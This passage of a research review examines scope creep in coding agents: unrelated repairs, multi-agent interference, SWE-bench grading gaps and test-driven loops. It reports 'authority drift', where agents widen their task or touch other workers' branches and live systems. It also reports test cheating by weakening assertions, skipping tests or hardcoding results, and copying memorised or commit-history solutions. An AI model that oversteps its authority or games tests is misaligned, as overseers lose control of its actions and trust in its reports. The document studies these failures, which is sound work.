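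Dividing the work creates another weakness. In a minority of cases, the hierarchy failed where the single agent succeeded. Xu and colleagues read those runs and found that the orchestrator had accepted a sub-agent's mistake as fact. It might also accept the claim if a sub-agent wrongly reported that the two rounding failures were part of the date bug.

Adding more sub-agents did not help much. On SWE-bench Live, the system resolved 49 of the 300 issues with one sub-agent, 60 with two, 49 with three, 50 with four and 41 with five. Sub-agents with human-designed roles scored 14.0% on Live, slightly above the single agent, but 47.4% on Verified, slightly below it. It is hard to generalize about teams of agents from these results.

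### When several agents find the same failures

In the Agyn team, one engineer is responsible for the code on each task. Many teams have several, and each of them has to deal with any unrelated failure. Two agents working on different issues in the same repository would both find the nine failures in their baseline runs, and they might fix the rounding bug in incompatible ways.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) measured how often two agents succeed when their edits overlap, though the overlap did not come from shared test failures. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same project, and the features were compatible but required overlapping code. The agents worked in separate containers and could message each other. The researchers then merged the two patches and ran the tests for both features. Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the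 time, roughly half as often as one agent adding both features alone.

Messages reduced merge conflicts but did not clearly change the success rate. The agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write incompatible code. When Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs, they attributed 42% of the failures to one agent ignoring work that its partner had clearly described. An agent that says it is fixing the rounding bug therefore can't rely on its partner to leave the bug alone.

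On a small set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The models are from 2025, and the researchers chose tasks that were likely to produce overlap. Agents working on separate issues could avoid much of the overlap, for example by staying out of unrelated code.

Geng and Neubig show that telling agents not to interfere with each other is not always enough. In their system, a manager splits a large job among several engineer agents, each with a separate working copy of the repository. They compared this with a version in which the engineers shared one copy and were told not to interfere with each other. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, separate copies scored 59.1% on a benchmark of writing Python libraries, against 56.1% for the shared copy and 53.1% for a single agent. On a benchmark of reproducing research papers, separate copies scored 63.3%,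 while the shared copy scored 55.5%, below the single agent's 57.2%.

Their engineers also run only the tests that directly import or mention the files they have changed, and they must clear every failure among those tests before submitting their work. In the date example, this rule would leave out the plotting, download and rounding tests, so the engineer would have no reason to touch them. It would probably also leave out the calendar export test, which imports the export code and reaches the parser only through it, so the engineer would miss that test's evidence about the bug. When no test clearly matches the changed files, the engineer runs the project's default test command instead and must clear whatever fails.

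That strictness makes sense for the library benchmark, where the agents start from a skeleton and write code until its tests pass, so nearly every failing test is part of the job. Good results on such tasks don't show that the same rule suits an agent with a single bug to fix.

In 2026 Anthropic ran a much larger team on a similar job. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents, working in parallel on a shared codebase, wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines that can build the Linux kernel. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. A press article, *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*, quotes his warning that the program that checks the agents' work has to be nearly perfect, because otherwise "Claude will solve the wrong problem." With 16 agents relying on the same tests, a misleading test failure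 could send many of them after the wrong problem at once.

### Edits that arrive in the middle of a task

If agents do share a workspace, one agent's repair can change the code while another is working on it. Tan and colleagues studied a similar situation with a simulated user in place of the second agent. When the agent reached the code relevant to its task, the harness made a small edit there that conflicted with the correct fix and sent a message that the user had changed something. The harness could do this up to three times in a run.

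The average share of tasks resolved fell by 7.7 percentage points across the nine models. The drop was 1.3 points for GPT 5.5 and 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. The researchers also tested edits that were in line with the task but did not solve it. Across seven of the models, those edits changed the average by only 0.1 points, while the conflicting edits lowered it by 7.2 points.

Other people's edits therefore caused few problems unless they interfered with the fix. By analogy, a teammate that repairs the rounding bug would probably do little harm to an agent working on dates, but one that downgrades a library used by the date parser might do a lot. The loss can't be assumed to be as large in ordinary scope creep, though, because Tan and colleagues kept only edits that made the developers' own fix fail.

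When a conflicting edit turned a success into a failure, the agent had left the conflicting code in place 63.3% of the time. More testing did not reliably help. Among the runs where the agent acted against the edit, successful and failed runs both had a median of one test command after the last edit. Success depended more on whether the agent looked in the right place and tested the behaviour that had changed.

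Edits by others also make a baseline less useful. If a teammate breaks the calendar export after the agent has recorded which tests fail, the export test's failure will look like a regression that the agent caused. The agent may then try to repair the teammate's mistake, or undo its own correct fix because the test began failing around the same time. To avoid this, the agent has to check what else has changed since the baseline run.

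### Drift as a question of permission

Benkovich and Valkov treat the detours mostly as a consequence of old code and broken infrastructure. Pang and colleagues look at a broader version of the problem, which they call "authority drift", in which an agent takes a broad objective as permission to widen its task, change another worker's branch, touch a live system or use some other power it was not meant to use. For example, an agent told to "keep working until the tests pass" could take that as permission to edit anything that any test depends on.

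Pang and colleagues run five specialised agents on MewDesign, a commercial design product. One agent writes a plan for an issue, and a person must approve that exact version. A builder agent then carries out the plan and may not expand its scope, while another agent compares the resulting changes with the plan. A builder that noticed the rounding bug while fixing dates would have to leave it for a different plan. On the Agyn team, by contrast, another language model decides whether to let an engineer go further.

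The restriction depends partly on written instructions and partly on which tools an agent can use at each stage, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the software does not block every forbidden action. They list authority drift among the failures that recurred in long-running work, but give no example or count. Their audit covers 50 records created over less than three days in July 2026. Five pull requests reached the last check before a test release; three went ahead and two stopped. Those figures show that the process can halt, but not how often a builder tried to exceed its plan. All four authors work for the company, and the person who designed most of the system also carried out the audit.

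They suggest that future studies measure how often agents attempt or complete actions outside their authority. For an agent assigned to the date parser, that count would include a repair to the plotting code that it tried and then undid.

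## What SWE-bench scores show and miss

A SWE-bench score is the share of tasks an agent resolved. Each task is marked only as resolved or not, so the score doesn't show how many repairs the agent made outside the issue, whether it kept them or undid them. How much an agent gains or loses by working on unrelated tests depends on how the benchmark decides that a task is resolved.

### How the benchmark grades one patch

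Suppose an agent submits a patch that fixes the date parser, repairs the rounding bug, rewrites two plotting files and leaves a debugging script behind. The grading code in SWE-bench's *Harness API* would process it in four steps:

1. Start a fresh container from the task's prepared image and apply the patch. If the patch won't apply, the task is not resolved.
2. Run an evaluation script under a time limit and save its output.
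3. Parse the output to find out which tests passed, failed or were skipped.
4. Look up the tests on the task's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass lists. The task is resolved only if every test on both lists succeeds.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) notes that the script runs only the test files that the developers changed. For the date issue, that might be a single file of date tests. The rounding, plotting and download tests would not run, so the patch would get the same result as a five-line fix to the parser.

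The test file that SWE-bench runs could also contain an unrelated fail-to-fail test, which fails both before and after the reference fix. A comment in the grading code describes repairing one as "Success (Extra Credit)", but agents never receive that credit. The calculation is off by default, and the function that decides whether a task is resolved doesn't turn it on or supply a list of fail-to-fail tests.

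The code counts a skipped fail-to-pass test as a failure, because otherwise a patch could cause all of them to be skipped and still count as resolving the task. But it counts a skipped pass-to-pass test as a success, so an agent would not be penalized if its patch caused some of the older date tests to be skipped.

If the output contains no readable test results, the harness checks for signs of a broken environment, such as an unreachable network or a lack of memory. It flags the run but still counts the task as unresolved.

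### What the scoring rewards

| What the agent does besides fixing the issue | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|
| Repairs a test that the reference patch leaves failing | None |
| Refactors code without changing what it does | None |
| Leaves an unused script in the repository | None |
| Breaks a test in a file that the benchmark doesn't run | None |
| Breaks a pass-to-pass test | Unresolved |
| Runs out of steps before fixing the issue | Unresolved |

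The risk from extra repairs can be estimated from two probabilities: r, the chance that the fix alone resolves the task, and q, the chance that one extra repair breaks a counted test. If the repairs are independent, an agent that makes k of them resolves the task with probability r(1 − q)^k. With r at 72% and nine extra repairs, that probability falls to about 66% if q is 1% and to 71.4% if q is 0.1%. The second drop is too small to notice on 500 tasks.

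SWE-bench scores therefore penalize scope creep only weakly. The agent never sees the scoring tests, so the scores mainly influence the people who design harnesses. If an agent resolved 360 tasks under each of two sets of instructions, the designers would have no reason, based on the score, to prefer the set that produced smaller patches.

An environment repair can still help indirectly if it lets the agent run the date tests and check its fix.

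### Damage in the tests that do not run

Wang and colleagues measured how much damage the benchmark misses by running so few test files. They took 877 patches from the agents CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. They ran every available test file in the repository with the agent's patch and then with the reference patch. They recorded a fault when a test passed with the reference patch but failed with the agent's, and they re-ran those tests 20 times to remove flaky ones.

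This comparison doesn't penalize agents for pre-existing failures. For example, a download test that fails because it has no network access will fail under both patches. If the whole test suite had to pass, that failure would count against the agents.

The study found faults in 68 patches, or 7.8%. Removing these patches lowered the systems' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. In one Django task, CodeStory's new code for encoding session data did not match the existing code for decoding it. The test that exposed the mismatch was in a file that SWE-bench doesn't run.

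The Django fault came from the fix itself, so it is a regression without scope creep. The 7.8% doesn't separate such cases from damage caused by unrelated edits. It also leaves out every extra edit that broke nothing, and the researchers deliberately excluded patches that violated only coding conventions.

### Patches that do more than the developers did

The same researchers then looked for differences that the developers' tests would miss. Their tool, PatchDiff, gives a language model the agent's patch and the reference patch, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%.

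They read a sample of 77 of these patches to see what had caused the difference.

| Cause of the difference | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both patches make the same change in different ways | 36 | 46.8% |
| The agent's patch makes an additional change | 21 | 27.3% |
| The two patches have no change in common | 16 | 20.8% |
| The agent's patch lacks a change that the developers made | 4 | 5.2% |

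Additions were about five times as common as omissions, so agents more often did too much than too little, at least among passing patches. The 27.3% figure comes from a sample that included only passing patches with a detected difference. If the sample is typical, additions caused the difference in about 8% of all passing patches.

Many of the additions probably weren't scope creep. Thirteen of the 21 handled more situations, such as unusual inputs, and some of those checks may have been sensible. The clearest scope creep was in three patches that resolved the issue but also included an irrelevant change that made them wrong. In one, LearnByInteract fixed a Django bug but repeated a nearby line, which put duplicate entries in a list. These were only three of the 77 patches, but PatchDiff would have missed any needless edit that didn't change the program's behaviour.

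Wang and colleagues judged 22 of the 77 patches certainly incorrect and four correct. They could not decide on the other 51, and patches that go beyond a vague issue often end up in this group. One author did most of the labelling and consulted a second on doubtful cases.

Stronger tests don't necessarily reveal more scope creep. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests and compared the agents' patches with the reference patch on them. Two of the researchers reviewed the disagreements by hand. The additional tests showed that 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had inadequate tests and that 92 of the 584 passing patches for those tasks were wrong.

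Most of these tests were designed to check whether a patch had really solved the issue. One issue was about making a curve-fitting function handle missing data, but the original test covered only inputs that both had gaps. An agent's patch passed that test but raised an error when just one input had a gap, because the agent had fixed only part of the problem.

Yu and colleagues also found that the benchmark's parser misread some test names. In one Django task, it recorded a line of description, "Regression for #9362", as a test name. Their corrected parser changed the recorded test lists for 271 of the 500 tasks and exposed 79 patches that should not have passed. Together, the new tests and parser overturned 169 passing results on the Verified set, in submissions up to December 2024. Damage can evidently go unnoticed even in a file that the benchmark runs.

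### What maintainers would have merged

A maintainer can reject a patch for needless refactoring even if it passes the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, covering 95 tasks, without being told whether a person or a model had written the code. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

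The maintainers would have merged a little under 40% of the passing patches. They also reviewed 47 of the developers' own patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for that strictness, METR concluded that about half of the passing patches would not be merged. On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score. The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain because METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the 47-patch baseline.

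For each rejection, the maintainers chose a main reason: the patch failed to do its job, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, which could mean verbose code or a failure to follow the project's conventions. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the recent Claude models. The categories don't isolate scope creep, because a maintainer who disliked an unrelated clean-up might have filed it under quality with other complaints, such as bad variable names.

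The review's setup would also have hidden some scope creep. METR removed stray debugging files before the maintainers saw the patches, since nobody had told the agents to clean up after themselves. The maintainers had no working CI and were asked to ignore the projects' testing requirements. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor could have removed an unwanted edit after the first review. The study is strong evidence that passing patches often need more work, but it can't show how many strayed from the issue.

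A language model could do some of this reviewing more cheaply. In *SWE-Cycle*, Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a judge that works out from the issue and the official patch what a fix has to do, reads the agent's code, then runs tests and examines the raw output. Its criteria cover the root cause, the expected behaviour and important edge cases. These all concern whether the fix is right, so the judge might still give full marks to a date fix with nine extra repairs. Someone could add a criterion for whether each edit was needed.

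The benchmark also has a setting in which the agent receives a bare repository and must build the environment, fix the issue and write tests in one session. Guan and colleagues report that success rates are much lower there than when agents do each job separately. An agent in this setting is more likely to face failures caused by its own set-up, but installation problems could lower success rates without any scope creep.

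### When the benchmark's tests are wrong

A low score is also a poor guide to scope creep, because some tests reject good patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The rate is probably lower for the other 362 tasks, because the audit concentrated on tasks that were difficult for o3.

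The largest group, 35.5% of the audited tasks, had tests that were too narrow. In a task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation. That name does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix fails if it gives the function another name. If an agent submitted such a fix and also tidied unrelated files, someone reading the failed run could easily blame the tidying.

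Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide, checking behaviour that wasn't in the description. One task comes from a pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, that fixed three separate issues with a function for finding roots. The agent sees the description of only one issue, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue correctly and still failed. On this task, an agent that went beyond its issue and happened to fix the other two would score higher than one that fixed only the described issue.

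A strict test-driven loop probably wouldn't help, though, because the developers likely added the tests for the other two bugs along with their fix. The agent would have to notice the bugs by reading the function.

METR found far fewer wrongly rejected patches. When its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, they found a valid patch for only one task. The two results are compatible, because METR took patches from three projects and OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model had failed to solve. The share of unresolved tasks that is due to bad tests depends heavily on which tasks are left, and it grows as models improve.

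OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the issue for some tasks, presumably from training. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. Memorisation is a particular problem for studying scope creep because an agent that has memorised the developers' short fix may make fewer unrelated changes than it would on an unfamiliar bug.

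OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

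### Measuring scope creep directly

Better tests would make the score more accurate, but it would still measure only whether the fix works. To measure scope creep, researchers need the agent's trajectory as well as its final patch. Four measures would capture most scope creep.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on baseline failures | Share of steps spent on tests that already failed and don't concern the issue | Some investigation is needed to find out whether a failure is relevant |
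| Edits after the fix works | Lines changed after the scoring tests first pass | Weak tests pass too early, and some later edits are useful |
| Unneeded files | Remove each changed file from the patch in turn, and see whether the fix still works | Weak tests make necessary edits look unneeded |
| Repaired baseline failures | Count unrelated tests that failed at the start and pass at the end | Failed repairs don't appear |

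Suppose the date agent takes 80 steps. By step 30, the parser is correct and all the scoring tests pass. The agent has spent six of those 30 steps reading the error messages from the nine unrelated failures, which is reasonable. It spends the next 40 trying to repair the plotting and download tests, gives up on the downloads, and uses the last ten to clean up. Its final patch contains the parser, a new date test and two plotting files.

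The agent spent 46 of its 80 steps on unrelated failures, including 40 steps trying to fix them. SWE-bench would record the task as resolved, even though two of the four files in the patch were unneeded.

Removing files from the patch one at a time is a fairer way to find unneeded ones than comparing it with the reference patch. The comparison would be simpler, but it would penalize agents for solving the problem differently. The new date test needs an exception, since the parser works without it but a reviewer would want it. The researcher also has to remove edits that depend on each other together. If one plotting file calls a function that the agent added to the other, removing either file alone may break the program.

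SWE-bench's scoring tests are too weak to determine which edits a fix needs. In the Django task with mismatched session code, the tests would have passed even though the fix was incompatible with code elsewhere. It would be better to run the full test suite and compare the results with those of the reference patch, as Wang and colleagues did. Someone could then read the edits that seem unneeded.

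SWE-bench's unused "extra credit" option could help with the fourth measure. If someone supplied the lists of fail-to-fail tests and turned the option on, the harness would report which of those tests a patch had repaired. The harness would have to run more test files to detect most of these repairs.

### An experiment with planted failures

These measures could show how often agents stray, but the cause would remain uncertain, because repositories with many failing tests may also be harder to work on. A fuller version of the comparison adapted from *Switch-SWE* could separate the two. The researchers would start with repositories whose whole suites pass and make four versions of each:

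- one with no added failures;
- one with three unrelated failures;
- one with nine unrelated failures;
- one with a failure that looks unrelated but comes from the reported bug, like the calendar export test.

Agents would attempt each version under two sets of instructions. The first would be to keep working until the tests pass, and the second would be to fix the issue, avoid causing new failures and report unrelated ones. The model, tools and step limit would stay the same. Each agent would attempt every version several times because its choices vary between runs.

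The fourth version matters because an agent could score perfectly on the other three by ignoring every baseline failure.

The added failures should include a missing network connection, an incompatible library and a real bug, because each can lead agents off task in a different way. The researchers would need to keep these failures out of the scoring tests and confirm that the reference patch still resolves the issue and leaves the added failures in place. They should also check that the original tests still behave as recorded. Guan and colleagues ran such a check on 523 tasks and had to discard 34.

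Agents must not be able to discover the study's design. A commit that adds nine broken tests would reveal it, so the researchers should remove the project's history. This would also prevent agents from copying the fix. Using issues published after the models were trained would reduce the chance that an agent already knows the answer.

The experiment would need far fewer runs if it measured behaviour instead of relying on scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the resolved rate from 70% to 65%, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need nearly 1,400 independent runs in each condition. To detect a rise from 5% to 20% in the share of runs with an unrelated repair, they would need only about 75 in each. Repeated runs on the same issue are not fully independent, so both numbers would be higher in practice, but the difference between them would remain large.

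If unrelated repairs increased with the number of added failures only under the first set of instructions, the strict loop would be the likely cause. If they increased just as much under both sets, agents would be responding to the failures themselves, and changing the stopping rule would not be enough to prevent the unrelated repairs.

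## Experiments on tests as feedback

Several experiments have varied which tests a coding agent has or its instructions for using them. None deliberately introduced unrelated failures, but the results still give a fair idea of when a failing test helps or misleads an agent.

### When every failing test belongs to the issue

Some of the strongest results for a test-driven loop come from a system called TDFlow. Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025), in *TDFlow*, report that it resolved 88.8% of the tasks they could run on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the benchmark. Unlike an ordinary SWE-bench agent, TDFlow had the developers' own tests from the start. It works in rounds:

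1. Run the failing tests and collect their error messages.
2. Have one agent read the code and write a patch. This agent can't edit files or run commands.
3. Apply the patch and run the tests that should start passing, along with those that should keep passing.
4. Start a separate agent for each test that fails. It examines that one test in a debugger and writes a report.
5. Send the failed patch and the reports back to the first agent, which writes a new patch for the original code.

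The loop ends when every listed test passes or after ten rounds. Each new patch starts from the original code, so half-finished repairs don't accumulate.

Han and colleagues gave the same tests to four other systems and ran all of them on GPT-4.1. Agentless came second with 61.0%, and the other three scored between 47.8% and 49.0%. TDFlow's score leaves out 22 tasks that the researchers could not run, and counting those as failures would lower it to about 82%.

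In this setting, the agents never have to decide which failures matter. For the date issue, TDFlow would receive the test that expects 3 April and a list of passing tests to protect, but not the nine unrelated failures. When every failing test belongs to the issue, the strict and issue-scoped stopping rules are equivalent. TDFlow also tells each debugging agent whether its test reproduces the bug or checks existing behaviour. The 22 excluded tasks had tests whose results changed depending on whether they ran alone or as part of the suite, so excluding them also removed some of the failures most likely to confuse an agent.

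In a second experiment, on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 writing the patches, TDFlow scored 94.3% with the developers' tests and 68.0% when it had to write its own. When all the tests it wrote were valid (that is, fail-to-pass), it scored 93.3%. Han and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is now writing a good reproduction test, not passing one. That may be too strong, since an issue that is easy to write a test for is probably also easier to fix. The developers' tests given to TDFlow were also used to grade it, and Wang and colleagues found that faulty patches can pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.

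Agents have a reason to cheat when their only goal is to pass tests. Three engineers checked 800 TDFlow runs that used the developers' tests and found cheating in only seven. Their checklist included weakened assertions (the lines that define a test's expected result), skipped tests and results written into the code to match a test. But TDFlow stopped patches from changing the test folders, so the low count is weak evidence of what agents would do with free access to the tests. The checklist also treated changed dependency versions and CI settings as possible signs of cheating. The Agyn agents made similar changes when old infrastructure got in their way, so the same edit can be either cheating or an honest attempt at a repair.

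### Telling the agent which tests to run

Most agents don't receive a list of relevant tests, but software can estimate one from the code. Alonso and colleagues built a tool that does this, also called TDAD. It reads every Python file in a project and records which functions call each other, which files import each other and which classes build on others. It then links tests to code, mainly by name, so that test_dates.py goes with dates.py. When several files match, it picks the one in the nearest folder.

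To find the tests that a change might affect, TDAD scores each link between a test and the changed code:

score = 0.7 × weight of the link type + 0.3 × confidence in the link

If an agent changed the date parser, the scores would look like this:

| Test | Link to the parser | Weight | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date test | Tests it directly | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.965 |
| Calendar export test | Reaches it through one to three calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.658 |
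| Test that only imports the parser's file | Import | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.485 |
| Rounding test | None | none | none | not listed |

The tool counts 0.8 and above as high and below 0.5 as low, and selects at most 50 tests by default. In principle, it would find the calendar export test, which Geng and Neubig's narrower rule would probably miss.

The agent receives a text file that matches test files to source files, without the scores, and 20 lines of instructions to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and fix any failures. The instructions don't mention a baseline run. If a listed test file also contained one of the failing download tests, the agent would have the same reason to fix that failure as under a strict loop.

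Alonso and colleagues tested the tool on the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small model run on consumer hardware. They compared runs with an ordinary prompt, runs with added instructions for test-driven development, and runs with both those instructions and the map.

| Result | Ordinary prompt | Test-driven instructions | Instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
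| Tasks resolved | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Tasks with a patch | 86% | 75% | 74% |
| Pass-to-pass tests broken | 562 of 9,245 | 799 of 8,040 | 155 of 8,536 |
| Share of those tests broken | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Patches that broke at least one | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Instructions to work test-first seemed to make the damage worse, while telling the agent which tests to check seemed to reduce it. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the long test-first instructions crowded useful code out of the model's context. They also say agents with those instructions tried more ambitious fixes and touched more files. That would be relevant to scope creep, but they give no file counts.

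Five tasks account for almost all of the difference, so the evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. In one of them, a single patch under the ordinary prompt broke all 322 pass-to-pass tests. On the other tasks, the agents broke 156 tests (1.8%) with the ordinary prompt, 112 (1.6%) with test-driven instructions and 143 (1.7%) with the map. On four of the five tasks, the agent with the map submitted no patch, so it couldn't break anything. On the fifth, it broke 12 tests, while the agent with instructions alone broke four.

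The map may have made the agent more cautious, as Alonso and colleagues argue, but agents with instructions alone failed to submit a patch almost as often. The paper is also unclear about exactly what the agents with the map received. It credits the 20-line instructions with part of the improvement, yet describes both those instructions and the exported map as products of a tuning process that seems to have come later.

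A smaller experiment used a different model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 25 tasks. With the map, the number of resolved tasks rose from six to eight and the number of tasks with a patch rose from 10 to 17. Neither group broke any tests. The two extra resolved tasks could easily be luck. No group received test-driven instructions alone, so the experiment can't show whether those instructions do harm on a second model.

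The tuning process started with 107 lines of instructions, and cutting them to 20 reportedly raised the share of tasks resolved from 12% to 50%. The 50% figure comes from ten tasks, but the 12% figure cannot, since 12% of ten is not a whole number, so the comparison probably mixes two samples. Alonso and colleagues warn that long instructions may not harm stronger models that have room for more text.

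### Tests that agents write for themselves

An agent without the developers' tests can write its own, but writing them more often does not seem to resolve many more issues. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined six models running in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 resolved 71.8% of tasks and wrote new test files on only 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking resolved 63.4% and wrote them on 97.6%.

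Comparing models can't isolate the effect of the tests, because the models differ in many other ways. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the prompts for four models and reran each on the same 500 tasks.

| Model | New instruction | Resolved before | Resolved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a new test file | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a new test file | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
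| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in resolved tasks was statistically significant, but for Kimi the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so writing tests may still help somewhat. The agents could also run the project's existing tests under either prompt, so the experiment measured the value of extra test files rather than of testing in general.

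Many of these files were barely tests in the usual sense. On the tasks it resolved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of five assertions and 20 print statements. A printed value can help an agent understand a bug, but a loop can't use it as a stopping condition.

Tests can also mislead an agent if they check the wrong thing or too little. *SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced mini-SWE-agent's step for reproducing a bug with each of three specialised test generators. The agent then had to make the generated test pass. On 100 bug-fixing tasks, the original agent resolved 74 and the three variants resolved 71, 71 and 73.

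| Test generator | Tasks with a valid test | Change in tasks resolved | Tasks with an invalid test | Change in tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-Otter++ | 50 | −1 | 50 | −2 |
| Issue2Test | 42 | 0 | 58 | −3 |
| AssertFlip | 70 | +2 | 30 | −3 |

An invalid test here is one that fails even with the reference patch. The correct fix can't satisfy such a test, so the small losses on those tasks are unsurprising. Valid tests didn't help either, which Guo and colleagues attribute to tests that cover only part of an issue.

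In one task, Django's admin pages displayed Chinese text as rows of codes. The bug affected both an editable form and a read-only page, but the generated test checked only the form. The agent fixed the form, saw the test pass and submitted its patch with the read-only page still broken. A strict loop would not have caught this unless an existing test had exposed the bug on the read-only page.

Guo and colleagues' system, SWE-Doctor, treats a failing test as evidence to investigate. It writes a test for each behaviour the issue asks for, runs each test in a debugger, and records where the failure seems to start and what values the program held. The agent then uses those records to write its patch and checks the patch against the list of requested behaviours.

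SWE-Doctor resolved an average of 75.7% of the bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified across five models, compared with 73.7% for mini-SWE-agent. On 107 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, it resolved 59.4%, compared with 50.5% for mini-SWE-agent, though many of that benchmark's tasks may be faulty. SWE-Doctor cost nearly twice as much per task as mini-SWE-agent on Verified.

A smaller comparison on 50 Pro tasks suggests that the debugging step helps most when the tests are invalid. On the tasks with invalid tests, an agent that used the tests as targets resolved 40.6%, the same as mini-SWE-agent. Adding the debugging step raised this to 53.1%, or about four more tasks. If that result holds up, even a test that no correct fix could pass may give an agent useful information, as long as the agent isn't required to pass it.

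### What a run-fail-fix routine misses

In Shang and colleagues' benchmark, agents update a Java project's tests after its code has changed, and test failures again help with only part of the task. The researchers ran seven combinations of model and agent software and compared the tests each one changed with those the developers had changed. They scored the match with F1, which is high only if an agent finds most of the right tests and picks few wrong ones.

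| What the tests needed | What the agent sees in a test run | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repair, because the code change broke them | A failure | 59.9% |
| An update, although they still passed | Nothing | 35.8% |
| To be written, because none covered the new behaviour | Nothing | 52.9% |

The jsoup change described earlier contains an example of the second kind. It altered where the library puts line breaks in its output. A test called unwrap() should have failed, but it removed all line breaks before comparing the results, so it kept passing. The developer rewrote the test to check the real output.

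Even when agents had failures to guide them, only 39–44% of the tests they changed or added matched the developers' choices across all three kinds. Their work still scored 88–99% on whether the tests compiled and passed, so a loop that stops once the tests pass would have accepted most of it. Some of the extra changes may have been useful, since the developers' choices were probably not the only reasonable ones.

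In the same study, a simple program mapped code to tests by listing every test that used a changed piece of code and sat in a file that imported the changed class. It found 66% of the tests that developers had changed, more than any of the agents did, but only 2% of the tests it listed were ones developers had changed. The list would be useless for choosing which tests to edit, but it could still help in choosing which tests to run, because running an irrelevant test only takes time. TDAD follows longer chains of calls and might find more. But the simple program missed a third of the relevant tests, so it would be risky to rely on such a map alone.

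### The case for running more tests

A small set of relevant tests can miss damage elsewhere, and *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* shows how that damage builds up. In its main experiment, an agent received 20 consecutive requests for the same project, building each on its earlier code. It started each request in a fresh conversation and wasn't told whether the last one had succeeded. After each request, hidden tests checked all the work so far.

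On average, the ten models finished 51% of these chains with every hidden test passing. Depending on the model, work on a later request broke a previously passing test in 23–43% of attempts. Agents eventually repaired only 14–33% of the tests that failed. They failed about twice as often on a request when the code it built on was already broken. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 95.8% of requests when no earlier one had failed, but on only 61.1% when three or more had.

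The agents usually submitted a request once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of a missed mistake. Models that reviewed finished work by reading the code judged it correctly only 53% of the time, so reading was not a good substitute for testing.

These results support running more than the tests nearest to a change, but running the whole suite would probably not have caught most of the damage. The broken tests usually covered an earlier request to the agent, and the agent never had those tests. To catch the damage, it would have needed to write good tests for each request and keep them in the project.

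Agents in the experiment also repaired more of their mistakes when the message about a failure was more specific. They repaired between a tenth and a third when it reported only that verification had failed, and between a quarter and a half when it named the failing test. Sending the less specific message after every failed request raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. It also raised the share of chains in which a test broke, by three to nine percentage points.

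Each of those messages was about a real mistake in the agent's work. If an agent received the same message because a download test had no network access, it would run the same risk of breaking something, but there would be no mistake to fix.

### If unrelated failures joined the loop

None of these experiments measured what an agent does about a test failure unrelated to its task, and some deliberately excluded such failures.

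| Experiment | How it dealt with unrelated failures |
|---|---|
| TDFlow | Left them off the list of tests to pass |
| TDAD | Scored only fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests |
| Chen and colleagues' prompts | Did not record whether agents met any |
| SWE-Doctor | Discards generated tests that fail because of the environment |
| Shang and colleagues' benchmark | Excluded commits where they occurred |
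| *BOBA* | Froze the dependencies and checked that the developers' code passed every hidden test |

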